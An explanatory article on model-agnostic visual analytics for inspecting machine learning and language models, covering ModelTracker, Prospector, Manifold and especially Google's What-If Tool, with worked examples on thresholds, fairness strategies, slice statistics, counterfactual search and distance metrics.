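# Model-agnostic visual analytics for language models: the What-If Tool, Shared Interest and multi-level designs

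## Studying a language model through its inputs and outputs

Visual analytics lets people explore computed results through linked, interactive graphics. Researchers and developers use it to study language models, which are programs that learn from large bodies of text to classify text, answer questions or write. Some visual analytics tools are model-agnostic, meaning that they work on models of very different designs. With these tools, users can compare a model's predictions across thousands of inputs, edit an input to see whether the prediction changes, or estimate which words the prediction depended on.

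*A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examines a sentiment classifier, a model that decides whether a sentence from a film review is favourable. The classifier was built on BERT, a language model with hundreds of millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its accuracy was 93.23%, which fits 813 correct answers and 59 mistakes on the dataset's 872 validation sentences. The developer would like to know whether the mistakes have anything in common and what the model based its correct answers on. A model could score 93% either by judging how the words in a sentence relate to each other or by simply counting the positive and negative ones. One expert whom Li and colleagues interviewed wondered which of the two a model does with long sentences.

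Most of the field's basic terms come up when the developer looks at a single sentence, such as "The film isn't good, though fans will like it." The dataset gives its correct answer, or label, as "negative". The model returns a prediction score between 0 and 1 for the class "positive", and a score above 0.5 counts as a positive prediction. Scores of 0.52 and 0.98 therefore count equally towards accuracy, although the model's confidence is much lower in the first case. To compute the score, the model splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "isn't" may become "is" and "n't". The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and its successive layers revise those numbers based on the surrounding tokens, so "good" near "n't" ends up with a different list from "good" alone.

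If the developer suspects that negation is causing errors, she can compute the model's accuracy on only the sentences that contain "not" or "n't". A subset with a shared property like this is called a slice. She can also compute a feature attribution, which gives each token a score that estimates its influence on the prediction. A high score for "good" and a score near zero for "n't" would suggest that the model overlooked the negation. If people have marked the words that justify the label, she can compare the attribution with these human annotations. A high score for a word with no bearing on sentiment, such as a director's name, may reflect a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in this dataset for reasons unrelated to the task.

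### What interactive graphics add

A short script can compute any of these things, but in practice developers mostly rely on simpler measures. Li and colleagues analysed questionnaires from 38 students and professional developers who build language models. They found that 89.5% watched the training loss (the error that training tries to reduce), 76.3% followed changes in accuracy and 34.2% used software made for understanding models. Half found it hard to tell why a model got particular samples wrong, and 78.9% found it hard to spot problems in the training data, such as incorrect labels. The respondents came from one university and one company, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. However, the experts who advised Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) on *CommonsenseVIS*, a tool for studying commonsense reasoning, described similar difficulties. They usually started from the accuracy score,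 pulled out the wrong answers and summarised by hand what these seemed to have in common, which they found tedious and hard to extend to larger sets.

Reading examples one by one is tedious, but a worse problem is that an analyst who can read only thirty sentences out of thousands has to choose which thirty. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021) point out in *Shared Interest* that attribution methods make this choice unavoidable because they explain one input at a time, usually as a heatmap over the words or pixels. As a result, analysts often look at a handful of cherry-picked cases.

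Suppose each of the 872 sentences is a dot, with its prediction score as the horizontal position and its label as the colour. Confident mistakes stand out because they sit at the wrong end of the axis for their colour. The developer draws a loop around them, and one linked panel lists the sentences while another counts their words. If "like" appears often, she filters the whole dataset for "like" to check whether mistakes are more common in those sentences or the word is common everywhere. Then she opens a few sentences and reads them. Each step takes seconds and depends on what the previous one showed, so a fixed report of summary statistics is a poor substitute.

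The same freedom makes it easy to find patterns that aren't real. Fifty-nine mistakes will form some pattern by chance, and a person who keeps regrouping the dots will find it. Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016) observed early on, in *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models*, that interpretation is a human activity that can be laborious and error-prone. A pattern on the screen is a hypothesis until somebody tests it on other data or by changing the model.

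These simple operations make up most of what such tools offer. Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, coded 184 papers from ten years of the main visualisation conference, 21.7% of them on language tasks. Selecting items appeared in 90.2% of the systems, details on demand in 66.3% and filtering in 58.7%. In 60.3% of the papers, users used what they learned to act on the data or the model through the tool itself, for instance by correcting labels or adjusting settings, while 15.2% reported no action.

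### ModelTracker, Prospector and Manifold

The dot display described above is close to ModelTracker, which Amershi, Chickering and colleagues (2015) built at Microsoft. They argued that error analysis interrupted model building because developers had to switch to another set of tools and try to connect summary statistics back to examples. ModelTracker displayed the examples themselves, arranged by prediction score, and let the developer open any of them directly. Practitioners used it often over six months of building real models. In a controlled experiment on debugging, participants preferred it to traditional tools, with no loss in model performance. Although this is good evidence that people liked ModelTracker, it doesn't show that the tool helped them build better models.

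ModelTracker showed how a model did on the data at hand. Prospector, which Krause, Perer and Ng (2016), in *Interacting with Predictions*, presented a year later, also let the user invent data. Its main case was a team of data scientists who were trying to predict the onset of diabetes from medical records. A user could open one patient's record, drag a slider for blood glucose or body mass index, and watch the predicted risk move. For the population as a whole Prospector drew partial dependence plots. To compute one, it takes a feature *f* (glucose, say) and a value *v*, sets the feature to that value in every one of the *N* records while leaving everything else alone, and averages the predictions:

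$$\mathrm{pdp}_f(v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{pred}(x_i)\quad\text{with }x_{if}=v$$

Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve. In one example, the curve for glucose should have risen steadily, since more glucose means more risk, but it dipped at the average value, a problem that an accuracy score would not have revealed. Many patients had no glucose measurement, and somebody preparing the data had filled the gaps with the average, so an average value in the data mostly indicated a missing measurement.

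The method is harder to apply to language. A medical record has a glucose column that can be varied roughly on its own, though even there, Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) note in *The What-If Tool* that Prospector relies on features being independent. A sentence has no such columns, and replacing "good" changes what the "n't" before it negates.

Manifold, a tool from the ride-sharing company Uber, was designed to compare several models at once (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018). For each pair of models and each class, it draws a scatterplot in which every point is an input, with one model's score on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. The quadrants show whether both models, one of them or neither chose the class, and colour shows whether the class was right. A user can therefore select the inputs on which one model is confidently wrong and the other is correct. A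 table then compares the features of the selected inputs with those of each class.

Their text example used excerpts from horror stories by Edgar Allan Poe, Mary Shelley and H. P. Lovecraft, labeled by author. A data scientist trained twelve classifiers. The best was a neural network that reads text in both directions, followed closely by naive Bayes, a much simpler method based on word counts. She selected the excerpts that the network confidently misattributed to Lovecraft but naive Bayes classified correctly. Most were by Poe. The most frequent word in the selected excerpts was "old", which is also very common in Lovecraft, so she considered removing the word or reducing its weight.

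The word "old" came from Manifold's count of words in the selected excerpts, not from a measurement of what the network responded to. It is a plausible explanation, but Zhang and colleagues warn that an explanation found this way need not be causal and that the user has to verify it by changing the model and testing again. The horror-story case does not include a retrained network to check this explanation.

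### Three grades of access

Prospector and Manifold need nothing from a model except its answers to inputs. Later tools carry the same "model-agnostic" tag and ask for a good deal more. Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *M²Lens*, describe model-agnostic methods as flexible enough to apply to any machine learning model, which leaves open what the user must be able to reach inside that model. Three grades of access are enough to sort the tools:

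- **Inputs and outputs only**, or black-box access. The user sends in a sentence and reads the result.
- **Gradients or embeddings as well.** A gradient measures how much the output would change if one nudged each number in the input's embedding slightly.
- **Layer states or parameters.** The user can read, and perhaps alter, what the model computes on the way to its output, or the numbers that it learned in training.

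An architecture-agnostic tool works on models of different designs but needs their gradients, embeddings or layer states. It may run on any model whose files the user has, but it can't run on a model the user can only query.

| Tool | What it takes from the model | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| What-If Tool | Predictions, from any function that the user supplies | Inputs and outputs |
| Shared Interest | Attributions from a separate method, which either queries the model or computes gradients | Inputs and outputs, or gradients as well |
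| DeepNLPVis | The state of each word at every layer | Layer states |
| CommonsenseVIS | Answers to queries for word importance; embeddings for its maps; parameters for editing the model | Different for each function |

The What-If Tool deliberately uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Wexler and colleagues argue that users can't always access a model's internals, and their usability studies found that people disliked having to write model-specific code. Shared Interest compares attributions with human annotations, so the access it needs depends on the attribution method. Boggust and colleagues ran it with LIME, which feeds a model many altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the outputs, and with Integrated Gradients, which requires access to the model's internals.

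DeepNLPVis, by Li and colleagues, is the clearest example of how the label "model-agnostic" can mislead. They call their method model-agnostic because it assumes nothing about the architecture, and it does handle both BERT and older kinds of network. But it requires access to the model's internals, because it adds noise to a word's internal state at each layer and measures the effect on the prediction score. With CommonsenseVIS, a user who could only query the model would keep the word-importance scores but lose the maps and the editing.

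The wider literature on access also has no settled vocabulary. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box" for limited access to internals, such as embeddings and sampling probabilities, and "white-box" for full access, which includes gradients. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead uses "grey-box" for access to the logs, system prompts and tool records that a company holds when it deploys another company's model. It is therefore safer to ask which quantities a tool needs than to rely on these labels.

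The need for prediction scores is easy to miss. Manifold and the What-If Tool treat scores as ordinary output, but a service that returns only a label such as "positive" doesn't supply them. Without scores, the dots in the developer's display have no horizontal position.

### Models behind a paid interface

A tool's access requirements matter most when the user reaches someone else's model through a paid interface. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access typical of most current third-party evaluations. A tool that needs gradients or layer states can't run there unless the provider exposes them, but one that needs only queries can, if the user pays for them. Boggust and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 altered copies per image; at that rate, attributions for the 872 validation sentences would take 872,000 queries. Providers also limit how fast customers may send requests, and *Expanding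 External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that such limits may keep evaluators from reaching statistically significant results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because it yields concrete evidence of how the system behaves. If a classifier labels a negative sentence positive, that is an error regardless of how the model works internally. But this evidence covers only the inputs tested, which are a tiny fraction of possible sentences. Casper and colleagues add that black-box methods are unreliable at finding failures that typical test sets miss, such as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. They also note that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's outputs on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

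Queries also can't show which part of a system produced an output. If a commercial service refuses to classify a review that contains a swear word, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. Queries can't show what data the model learned from, either. The developer of the film classifier can search her 67,349 training sentences for the director's name and count how often it appears with a positive label. A customer who sees the same odd attribution in a closed model can swap the name for another and see how the score changes, but needs the provider's cooperation to see the training data.

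## Comparing predictions across groups of inputs and between two models

Google released the What-If Tool in September 2018 as part of TensorBoard, a web application for monitoring and inspecting models. It came from PAIR (People + AI Research), a Google initiative to help more people examine and debug machine learning systems. In their launch announcement, Wexler and colleagues explained that answering a "what if" question about a model usually required writing one-off code, which was slow and excluded people who don't program. They first intended the tool for data journalists and activists as well as engineers. But users have to supply a trained model and a dataset, so in practice the audience was students, data scientists, product managers and others with some experience of machine learning.

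The designers revised the What-If Tool over 15 months. Four teams and eight individuals at Google tried a prototype on their own models, first while thinking aloud and then in their daily work for two to three weeks. Wexler and colleagues identified five user needs from these and later studies. Users wanted to test many hypotheses with little code, understand a model through several complementary charts, and try hypothetical inputs without access to the model's internals. They also wanted to examine performance on subsets defined by combinations of features, and to evaluate possible improvements to more than one model.

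To start the tool in a programming notebook, the user supplies a list of data points and a prediction function. For a classifier, the function takes the points and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each class. The tool works with any model that the user can query from Python, and the user can add a second model by supplying a second function. Google PAIR's *Getting Started in Notebooks* also describes how to use the tool without a model, by loading predictions that the user computed earlier. This suits a model behind a paid interface, but features that need new predictions stop working.

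The interface has three tabs. In the Datapoint Editor, the user arranges all the points into charts and opens or edits individual ones. The Performance + Fairness tab shows accuracy for the whole dataset and its slices. The Features tab summarises each column of the data, which can reveal a lopsided distribution before the user looks at any predictions. In the census data that Wexler and colleagues use as their running example, 90% of people have a capital gain of zero, while a few values range up to 100,000.

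### Charts made from individual points

The census example has 500 people and two models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One is a neural network and the other is a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features. Each person appears as a dot. The user can sort the dots into bins, position them within each bin and colour them according to features, scores or whether the prediction was correct.

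These few settings produce most of the standard charts. Binning the dots horizontally by label and vertically by prediction gives a confusion matrix, a grid that separates correct predictions from each kind of error. Binning them by hours worked per week gives a histogram. Google PAIR's *A Walkthrough with UCI Census Data* bins the dots by marital status and plots each bin with age on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis. The result is a row of small scatterplots with the same axes, known as small multiples. Married people are split fairly evenly between the two predictions, while most people in the other groups are predicted to have low incomes. As in ModelTracker, the user can open any dot to read its record.

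With two models loaded, the tool starts with a plot of one model's score against the other's, like Manifold's. The same controls can produce many other arrangements. People on whom the models agree lie near the diagonal. One person far from it received opposite predictions. The network gave a score of 0.336, below the threshold of 0.5, while the linear classifier predicted high income.

A dot on the diagonal shows only that the two models agree about that person. Both may be wrong, and the user has to colour the dots by correctness to find such cases. All the dots can also lie off the diagonal because one model gives everyone a higher score, even if both models rank people in the same order.

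A software engineer at a large technology company found a bug by noticing a consistent difference of this kind between two versions of a model. The model predicts a patient's health measurement from an earlier measurement, the time since then and other features. The first version's predictions were almost always higher than the second's. The engineer then plotted each patient's initial measurement against the value to be predicted in the training data. In the first version's data, the value to be predicted was almost always the larger of the two, which the engineer had not expected and did not see in the second version's data. The code that prepared the first dataset had swapped the first and last measurements.

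Nobody had suspected a problem because the same code had prepared the training, validation and test data, so the test set shared the fault and the error figures looked reasonable. The engineer said, "The model was just solving a different problem." The comparison exposed the fault because the second version didn't have it. Two models with the same swapped measurements would have agreed with each other. Wexler and colleagues report the case as evidence that the tool helps. It is good evidence, though a developer who had thought to plot those two columns in another program would have seen the same thing.

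### Slices, costs and thresholds

In the Performance + Fairness tab, the user selects the label column and one or two features to slice by. Slicing by sex and race, for example, gives a row for each combination, with its accuracy, percentages of false positives and false negatives, and confusion matrix. Wexler and colleagues wanted two-feature slices because a model can do well on the groups defined by each feature separately but badly on a combination. They cite Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that three commercial image classifiers performed worst on darker-skinned women.

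Comparing accuracy across slices can mislead when the slices contain different proportions of positive labels. Both census models were more accurate for women than for men at the default threshold, but only 18 of the 161 women in the sample earned more than $50,000, compared with 97 of the 339 men. A model that always predicted low income would be right for 89% of the women and 71% of the men.

The threshold is the lowest score that counts as a positive prediction. Lowering it catches more true positives and lets in more false ones, and the right balance depends on what each error costs. The tool's cost ratio *r* is the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. A screening test for a disease calls for a low ratio, because a false alarm only leads to another test. A face-recognition lock on a front door calls for a high one. Given *r*, the tool searches for the threshold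 *t* with the lowest total cost on the loaded data:

$$\mathrm{cost}(t)=r\cdot\mathrm{FP}(t)+\mathrm{FN}(t)$$

FP and FN are the numbers of false positives and false negatives at that threshold. When *r* is 1, minimising the cost is the same as maximising accuracy.

In principle, no search is necessary if a model's scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 really are positive. For a person with score *p*, the expected cost is *r*(1 − *p*) for a positive prediction and *p* for a negative one. The positive prediction has the lower expected cost whenever *p* exceeds *r*/(1 + *r*), which is 0.5 for a ratio of 1 and 0.67 for a ratio of 2. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* makes the same point, provided the dataset is also large and representative.

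In Google PAIR's walkthrough, which applies a linear classifier to 5,000 census records, the search gave 0.4 and 0.77 instead. The scores may have been poorly calibrated, or the optimum may have shifted because of chance variation in the sample. Accuracy was about 82% at both 0.4 and 0.5, so the choice of 0.4 depends on few records, and Google PAIR advises checking such a setting on a larger test set.

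### Five ways to set thresholds for groups

The tool can also choose thresholds slice by slice. It offers five strategies, which Weinberger, in *Playing with AI Fairness*, presents as the positions of five experts advising a mortgage lender:

| Strategy | How the thresholds are set |
|---|---|
| Single threshold | One threshold for everybody, at the lowest total cost |
| Group thresholds | A separate threshold for each slice, at the lowest cost within that slice |
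| Demographic parity | The same share of each slice receives a positive prediction |
| Equal opportunity | Among people whose label is positive, the same share of each slice receives a positive prediction |
| Equal accuracy | The same share of predictions is correct in each slice |

For demographic parity, the tool tries every threshold from 0 to 1 for one slice, in steps of 0.01. At each step, it finds the threshold for every other slice that comes closest to the same share of positive predictions, then adds up the penalty for errors across all slices. It keeps the combination with the lowest total. In the walkthrough, the model had predicted high income for 28% of men and 10% of women. The tool brought both shares to 16% by setting the threshold at 0.78 for men and 0.12 for women. If the predictions decided loans, a man with a score of 0.7 would be refused, while a woman with a score of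 0.2 would be approved.

In the sample of 500 people, demographic parity required thresholds of about 0.75 for men and between 0.32 and 0.38 for women. At those thresholds, one model recognised only 37 of the 97 high-earning men and the other only 33. Even a perfect classifier would fail demographic parity on this sample, since it would give positive predictions to 29% of the men and 11% of the women, though it would satisfy equal opportunity and equal accuracy. The choice of strategy therefore depends on whether the user thinks the labels are a fair basis for the decision, which cannot be calculated with the tool.

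Equal opportunity is easy to confuse with predictive parity. Wexler and colleagues' table of strategies defines equal opportunity by the share of correct predictions among people *predicted* positive, which lecture slides from the University of Illinois call predictive parity. The usual definition, which Weinberger also gives, uses the share of truly qualified people whom the model predicts positive. A lender that approved a single, very safe female applicant would have a perfect score for women under the first definition, even if it rejected many other women who would have repaid.

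A group of MIT students used equal opportunity to study stop-and-frisk practices in Boston. They trained a linear classifier on police records of encounters from 2011 to 2015 to predict whether officers searched or frisked the person. From the tool's analysis by race, they concluded that white people were the most advantaged, Asian people were at a significant disadvantage and Black people were at a slight disadvantage. However, the labels recorded whether officers carried out a search, not whether it was justified. With these labels, equal opportunity compares how often the model correctly predicts actual searches in each group, which is weak evidence about whether the officers treated the groups fairly.

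### How far to trust a small slice

With the parity thresholds, each census model misclassified 13 of the 161 women, or 8.1%. If the women are a random sample of those whom the model will meet, the Wilson interval gives a reasonable range for the true error rate. With an observed rate *p̂*, a slice of *n* people and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

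For 13 errors among 161 women (8.1%), the interval runs from 4.8% to 13.3%, so its upper end is nearly three times its lower end. The true error rate may well be higher than 8.1%, because the tool chose the thresholds using the same women's data. Halving the width of the interval would take roughly four times as many women.

The range is even wider for the errors that matter most to a particular group. One model missed 6 of the 18 high-earning women, and the interval for that rate runs from 16% to 56%. Slicing by a second feature makes the groups smaller. In a slice of 16 people with one error, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 28%. Users can sort slices by accuracy, but the smallest slices will tend to appear at the top and bottom of the list because their rates vary most by chance. Sorting by size, the default, is a safer way to read the table.

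### Fewer live links and a limit on size

In early versions, moving a threshold slider immediately rearranged the dots representing data points. Users found the constant movement confusing, and it slowed the tool down, although designers of visual analytics usually regard such tight linking as good practice. Wexler and colleagues replaced the dots in this tab with confusion matrices and ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. Users were much happier with this steadier view, since a person choosing a threshold wants to know how the error counts change, and counts are hard to read from hundreds of moving dots.

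The tool keeps its data in the memory of the user's computer. This protects records that the user may not send to a remote server and makes exploration smooth, but it limits the size of the dataset. On an ordinary laptop, the 2019 version could hold about 100,000 rows of a table with 10 to 100 columns, or about 2,000 images of 78 by 64 pixels. Wexler (2021), in *WIT 1.8.0 launched*, announced a tenfold increase, to hundreds of thousands of rows for simple tables. The 872 film-review sentences from the earlier example would fit easily, but a user with a training set of millions of documents would have to take a sample, in which rare kinds of input might hardly appear.

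### Slices of sentences

A census record has columns for sex, age and education that a user can slice by, but a dataset of sentences may have only the text and the label. Since nearly every sentence is unique, the user first has to derive properties from the text to group the examples. The tool accepts these properties as extra columns, even though the model never receives them. Google PAIR's *Adding Non-Input Features To Perform Subgroup Analysis* demonstrates this with a smile detector that takes only an image, while the user slices its results by the age group and gender recorded for each face.

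For the film classifier, the developer could add columns for negation, word count and topic. Slicing by negation and word count would show how accurate the model is on long sentences with a negation. Word count is a numeric feature, and the TensorBoard release notes list slicing by numeric features among the improvements made after the first versions. Word count is easy to compute correctly, but topic labels usually come from another model or from human readers, whose mistakes put sentences in the wrong slice.

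Google's text demonstration, *What-If Tool toxicity text model comparison* (2019), loads 1,000 Wikipedia comments and two models that score how toxic a comment is, meaning how rude it is or how likely it is to drive others out of a discussion. The developers of one model had tried to reduce its bias during training. Such bias was a known problem. According to TensorFlow, after Google's Perspective service launched, users found that words for race or sexual orientation were associated with higher toxicity scores. Slides in Data Council's archive from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, give the example "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today", which a naively trained model scored at 0.82.

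The notebook computes each comment's length and adds a column for each term in a list of words for groups of people, recording whether the comment contains that term. It includes an exercise in which users plot one model's score against the other's and look for patterns among the comments far from the diagonal. If the training worked, the second model should give lower scores than the first to harmless comments that mention gay people, while abusive ones should keep their high scores. The notebook doesn't report a result for this exercise.

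Its search for group terms is also crude. The code matches a string of letters anywhere in the comment, so "male" also matches "female", and a lower-case term misses the same word with a capital. Even correct matches can put a slur and a festival announcement in the same slice. Labels for the groups that a comment refers to would be better, and some datasets have them. TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators Example Colab* uses Civil Comments, a collection of about 2 million public comments, with identity labels on a subset. For most text, someone would have to add these labels, and rare groups would still yield small slices with wide intervals.

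### The tool's status in 2026

Google no longer actively develops the What-If Tool. Its latest release, version 1.8.1, dates from October 2021, according to RepositoryStats. In November 2022 a developer replied to a request on the official forum, Google Groups' *What-If Tool*, that the team had no plans to add features of that kind. The code last changed in September 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms. It is still public, and TensorFlow's documentation still explains how to open the tool in TensorBoard, but TensorBoard's *Releases* describe the plugin as "unsupported". Since version 2.12.3, TensorBoard has redirected users to the Learning Interpretability Tool, a newer Google program that began as a tool for language models.

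## Changing one input to see what the model does

The What-If Tool has three operations that can help explain why the neural network and the linear classifier gave one person in the census data opposite predictions. Accuracy figures for groups of people can't explain this. The user can edit the person's record and rerun the models, look up the most similar person who received the other prediction, or plot how the score changes as a single feature varies.

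### Editing a record

In the Datapoint Editor, users can change, add or delete any value in a record and rerun the models. The tool then displays the new score with the size and direction of the change. Users can also duplicate a record to compare several small edits with the original.

The person had a capital gain of $3,411. When Wexler and colleagues raised it to $20,000, the network's score rose from 0.336 to 0.991. The linear classifier predicted high income both before and after the edit, so the two models now agreed. For this person at least, the larger capital gain moved the network's score in the direction most people would expect.

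A changed prediction is less informative when the score was already close to the threshold. In Google PAIR's walkthrough, a linear classifier gave a 42-year-old a score of 0.472. Changing the age to 48 flipped the prediction but raised the score by only 0.038, to 0.510. Many other small edits would probably have flipped it too. The size of the change in score is a better guide to a feature's influence than whether the prediction flips.

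### The nearest person with the other prediction

A user who edits a record has to guess which feature matters. The What-If Tool can also search the loaded data for a counterfactual example, so the user doesn't have to guess. Google PAIR's *Find a Counterfactual* defines this as the most similar data point with a different classification. If the model predicts a number instead of a class, the two predictions must differ by more than a set amount, by default one standard deviation of all the predictions.

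Wexler and colleagues took the term "counterfactual" from Sandra Wachter and co-authors, who wrote about explaining automated decisions. They warn that Judea Pearl and others who study causation use it differently. In Pearl's sense, a counterfactual concerns what would have happened to the same person under other circumstances, whereas the What-If Tool returns a different person's record.

For the person with the $3,411 gain, the nearest person whom the network predicted to have a high income was slightly younger, worked more hours per week and had a capital gain of $0. This is puzzling because increasing the first person's capital gain had raised their score, yet this very similar person had a higher score with no capital gain. The longer working week might explain this, but a plot of the network's scores suggests another explanation.

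### Plotting the score as one feature varies

A partial dependence plot in the What-If Tool can cover one record or the whole dataset. For one record, the tool sets the chosen feature to ten evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data, and keeps every other feature fixed. It draws the resulting scores as a line and marks the classification threshold. For a categorical feature, such as education level, it tries the most common values and draws the scores as columns.

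For the whole dataset, the tool draws an averaged curve like Prospector's. Statisticians call the curve for a single record an individual conditional expectation curve, and *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) notes that the averaged curve is the mean of these.

With the linear classifier, the score rises steadily as capital gain increases. With the network, it falls between $0 and about $3,000, then rises towards 1 for large gains. A person with a gain of $3,411 is near the bottom of this dip, so changing the gain to either $0 or $20,000 raises the score. Both the edit and the nearest example are consistent with this curve. To check how much of the neighbour's higher score comes from the longer working week, a user could set the gain to $0 and leave age and hours unchanged.

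Google PAIR's *Visualize Partial Dependence Plots* offers a plausible hypothesis for the dip. Since most people have no capital gain, the network may treat zero as a special value that is weak evidence about income, while treating a small gain as a sign of low income and a large one as a sign of high income. The linear classifier can't do this because it has one weight for capital gain, so its score can only move in one direction as the gain rises.

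A user who kept the default settings could miss the dip. Capital gains in the data run from 0 to about 100,000, so ten evenly spaced values are about 11,000 apart, and the whole dip lies between the first two. Narrowing the range to 0–9,000 would put the values 1,000 apart and make the dip visible.

Averaging can also hide a pattern. If raising a feature adds 0.2 to the score for half of the records and subtracts 0.2 for the other half, the average line is flat even though the feature affects every prediction. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) includes this among the weaknesses that let people manipulate such plots. Looking at several individual curves is a simple precaution. *PDPilot*, a later visual tool, clusters these curves so that users can see whether records respond differently.

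### A flat line that exposed a bug

A machine learning researcher at a large technology company used the What-If Tool to find out how different features affected a production model that predicted a number. The researcher loaded a random sample of 2,000 test records, edited some values by hand and then looked at the partial dependence plots. The line for one feature, which the researcher had expected to matter a great deal, was flat for every record examined.

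The researcher suspected that the model never used the feature, and an inspection of the code confirmed this. A bug kept the feature from reaching the model when it served predictions. According to Wexler and colleagues, the bug had existed for some time and had been hurting the model's performance unnoticed. Engineers call this training-serving skew, because the model receives different inputs in use than it did in training.

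The individual plots were stronger evidence than a flat average would have been, because opposite effects can't cancel out within a single record. But a flat line can also occur if the model has learned to give the feature no weight, or if the effect is confined to a narrow range between the plotted values. The researcher used the plot to decide where to look, then found the problem by checking the code.

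### How the tool measures similarity

The nearest example depends on how the tool measures distance, and the default rule treats numbers and categories differently. For a numeric feature, it divides the gap between two records by the feature's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. For a categorical feature, two records with the same value have a distance of 0. If the values differ, the distance is the probability that two randomly chosen records would share a value. If *p<sub>v</sub>* is the share of records with value *v*, the distance on feature *f* between records *a* and *b* is

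$$d_f(a,b)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{|a_f-b_f|}{\sigma_f} & \text{if } f \text{ is numeric}\\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } f \text{ is categorical and } a_f=b_f\\[1ex] \sum_v p_v^2 & \text{if } f \text{ is categorical and } a_f\neq b_f\end{cases}$$

Suppose two records differ in age and in two categorical fields:

| Difference | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 45 and 38, with a standard deviation of 14 | 7 / 14 | 0.5 |
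| Different values in a two-valued field split 67/33 | 0.67² + 0.33² | 0.56 |
| Different values in a field with 500 equally common values | 500 × (1/500)² | 0.002 |

By default, the tool adds these up to get the L1 distance, which is 1.06 here. Wexler and colleagues chose this default because non-experts find it more intuitive. Users can switch to the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is 0.75 here and gives more weight to large differences on single features.

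Under this rule, a mismatch adds a lot to the distance when most records share one value, and almost nothing when a field has many values. The rule also ignores which values differ. If the data records education as a category, two neighbouring school grades are as far apart as primary school and a doctorate.

A few extreme values in a numeric feature can make ordinary gaps look small. If 499 people had no capital gain and one had a gain of $100,000, the standard deviation would be about $4,500, and a gap of $3,411 would count as 0.76 standard deviations. With five such people among the 500, the same gap would count as only 0.34, less than a five-year age gap. This may help explain why the search could return somebody with no capital gain as the closest match.

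Other distance rules can return different neighbours. *NICE* (2021), which also starts from the nearest real example with a different prediction, adds 1 for every categorical mismatch and divides numeric gaps by the feature's full range. With ages from 17 to 72, the seven-year gap in the table would add 0.13 to the distance, while each of the two categorical mismatches would add 1. A different value in the 500-valued field would change from the smallest contribution to one of the two largest.

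### Officer IDs in the Boston police study

A difference in a field with many possible values adds little to the distance between two examples, which matters for the MIT students' study of searches by the Boston police. The students had not planned to pay much attention to which officer was involved, but when they looked up nearest counterfactuals, they found pairs of encounters that differed only in the date and the officer's ID yet received different predictions. Wexler and colleagues say this happened for many data points, while the students wrote "some" in their own report.

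*Machine Learning Analysis on the Fairness of the Boston Police Department* (Kumar, Tang and Zhong, 2018) lists nine input features, all stored as text categories. From its counts for 50,000 test records, we can calculate the penalty for each mismatch, which would be about 0.79 for sex, 0.41 for race and 0.31 for age band. The penalty would be close to zero for the date and the officer's ID, which have many possible values. If 500 officers appeared equally often, the penalty for a different age band would be about 150 times that for a different officer.

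The search therefore favoured pairs that differed only in officer and date. Whenever the data contained such a pair with different predictions, that pair ranked ahead of any pair that differed only in age band. The distance rule partly determines how often officer IDs appear in the results, so their frequency can't show that the officer matters more than race or age.

Even so, the model does depend on the officer's ID. A trained classifier of this kind gives identical inputs the same score, so if two records differ only in officer and date, at least one of those two features must account for the different predictions. The distance rule affects which pairs the user sees but not the predictions.

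The students had separate evidence that the officer's ID was responsible. They replaced every ID with the same word, retrained the model and tested it again. Correctly predicted searches fell from 17.5% of all test records to 12.9%. Doing the same with the date left the figure at 17.1%, and none of the other seven features changed it by more than half a percentage point.

The students concluded that the officer was the most important feature, but another of their tests complicates this ranking. Retraining without the person's sex barely changed the results. Yet when they kept a trained model fixed and changed everyone in the test data to female, the share of people it predicted would be searched fell from 27.4% to 5.8%. This test is similar to an averaged partial dependence plot, except that it counts positive predictions instead of averaging scores.

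The two tests can disagree because 88% of the people in the data were men. Removing a feature that is the same for nearly everyone takes little information from the model, while changing everyone to female alters most of the records. Kumar and colleagues did not report the corresponding edit for officer IDs. The officer clearly affects the predictions, but whether the officer matters more than the person's sex depends on the test.

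### Why the default distance fails on sentences

For the film-review classifier, nearly every sentence is its own category. By the distance rule, any two of 872 unique sentences would be 1/872, or about 0.001, apart. According to Google PAIR's notebook guide, the default distance ignores unique text strings. Either way, "The film isn't good" is as far from "The film is good" as from a sentence about car chases. If the data also has columns for word count or negation, the nearest sentence depends only on those columns.

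In a notebook, the user can replace the default distance function with a custom one, which takes the selected data point and a list of others and returns the distance to each. Google PAIR suggests comparing embeddings when the inputs are images, and this can also work for sentences. The embeddings can come from a separate model, so the user still needs only the inputs and outputs of the classifier under study.

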